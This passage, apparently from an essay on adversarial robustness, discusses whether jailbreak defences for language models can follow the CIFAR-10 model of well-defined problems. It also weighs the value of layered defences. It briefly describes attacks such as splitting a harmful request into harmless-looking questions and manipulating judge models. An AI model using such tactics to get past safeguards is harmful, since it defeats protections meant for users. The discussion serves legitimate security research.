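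Finding the worst-case input is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can use gradients to adjust pixel values gradually, but text consists of discrete tokens, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can make errors or be manipulated by an attack. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

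Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have little hope with vaguer ones. They also discuss several objections:

- Language-model problems may look harder only because researchers are finally studying real security. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating real attacks is useful, but want papers to state whether they aim at security or at scientific understanding.
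- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent, because the model only has to avoid certain content in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
- Newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this may reflect better average behaviour, with little improvement against the strongest attacks.

The CIFAR-10 results support their call for well-defined problems more than their pessimism. Because the perturbation budget was fixed and the networks were available, Croce and Hein could expose inflated claims of robustness. Others could then build on the methods that held up, and robust accuracy rose by thirty points. Slow progress on images is weaker evidence about language models because the two problems differ in many ways. The pessimistic inference would look wrong if a jailbreak defence withstood years of attacks by outside experts with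 full access to the model while CIFAR-10 remained unsolved.

### One layer among several

Adversarial training might also be useful as part of a larger defence. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that machine learning resembles other large software systems, which also have unpredictable bugs and code that is hard to interpret, and that established security practices can help protect both.

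If a separate check stopped half of the successful attacks on the record network, the failure rate would fall from 26% to 13%, assuming the attacker ignores the check. An attacker who knows about both layers can look for an image that gets past both, as researchers have done with many detectors, so the real benefit could be much smaller. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have protected users, but warn that outsiders cannot properly test complex and secret defences.

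If other layers of defence block enough attacks that attackers supply less than about 7% of the pictures, the best ordinary classifier becomes a better choice than the record adversarially trained network. This break-even point assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack were ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point would fall to about 0.8%.

This position can be tested by having experts who know every layer attack the whole system. If they could defeat it about as easily as the classifier alone, the extra layers would add little security. If replacing the robust classifier with an ordinary one made no difference to their success, adversarial training should be removed.
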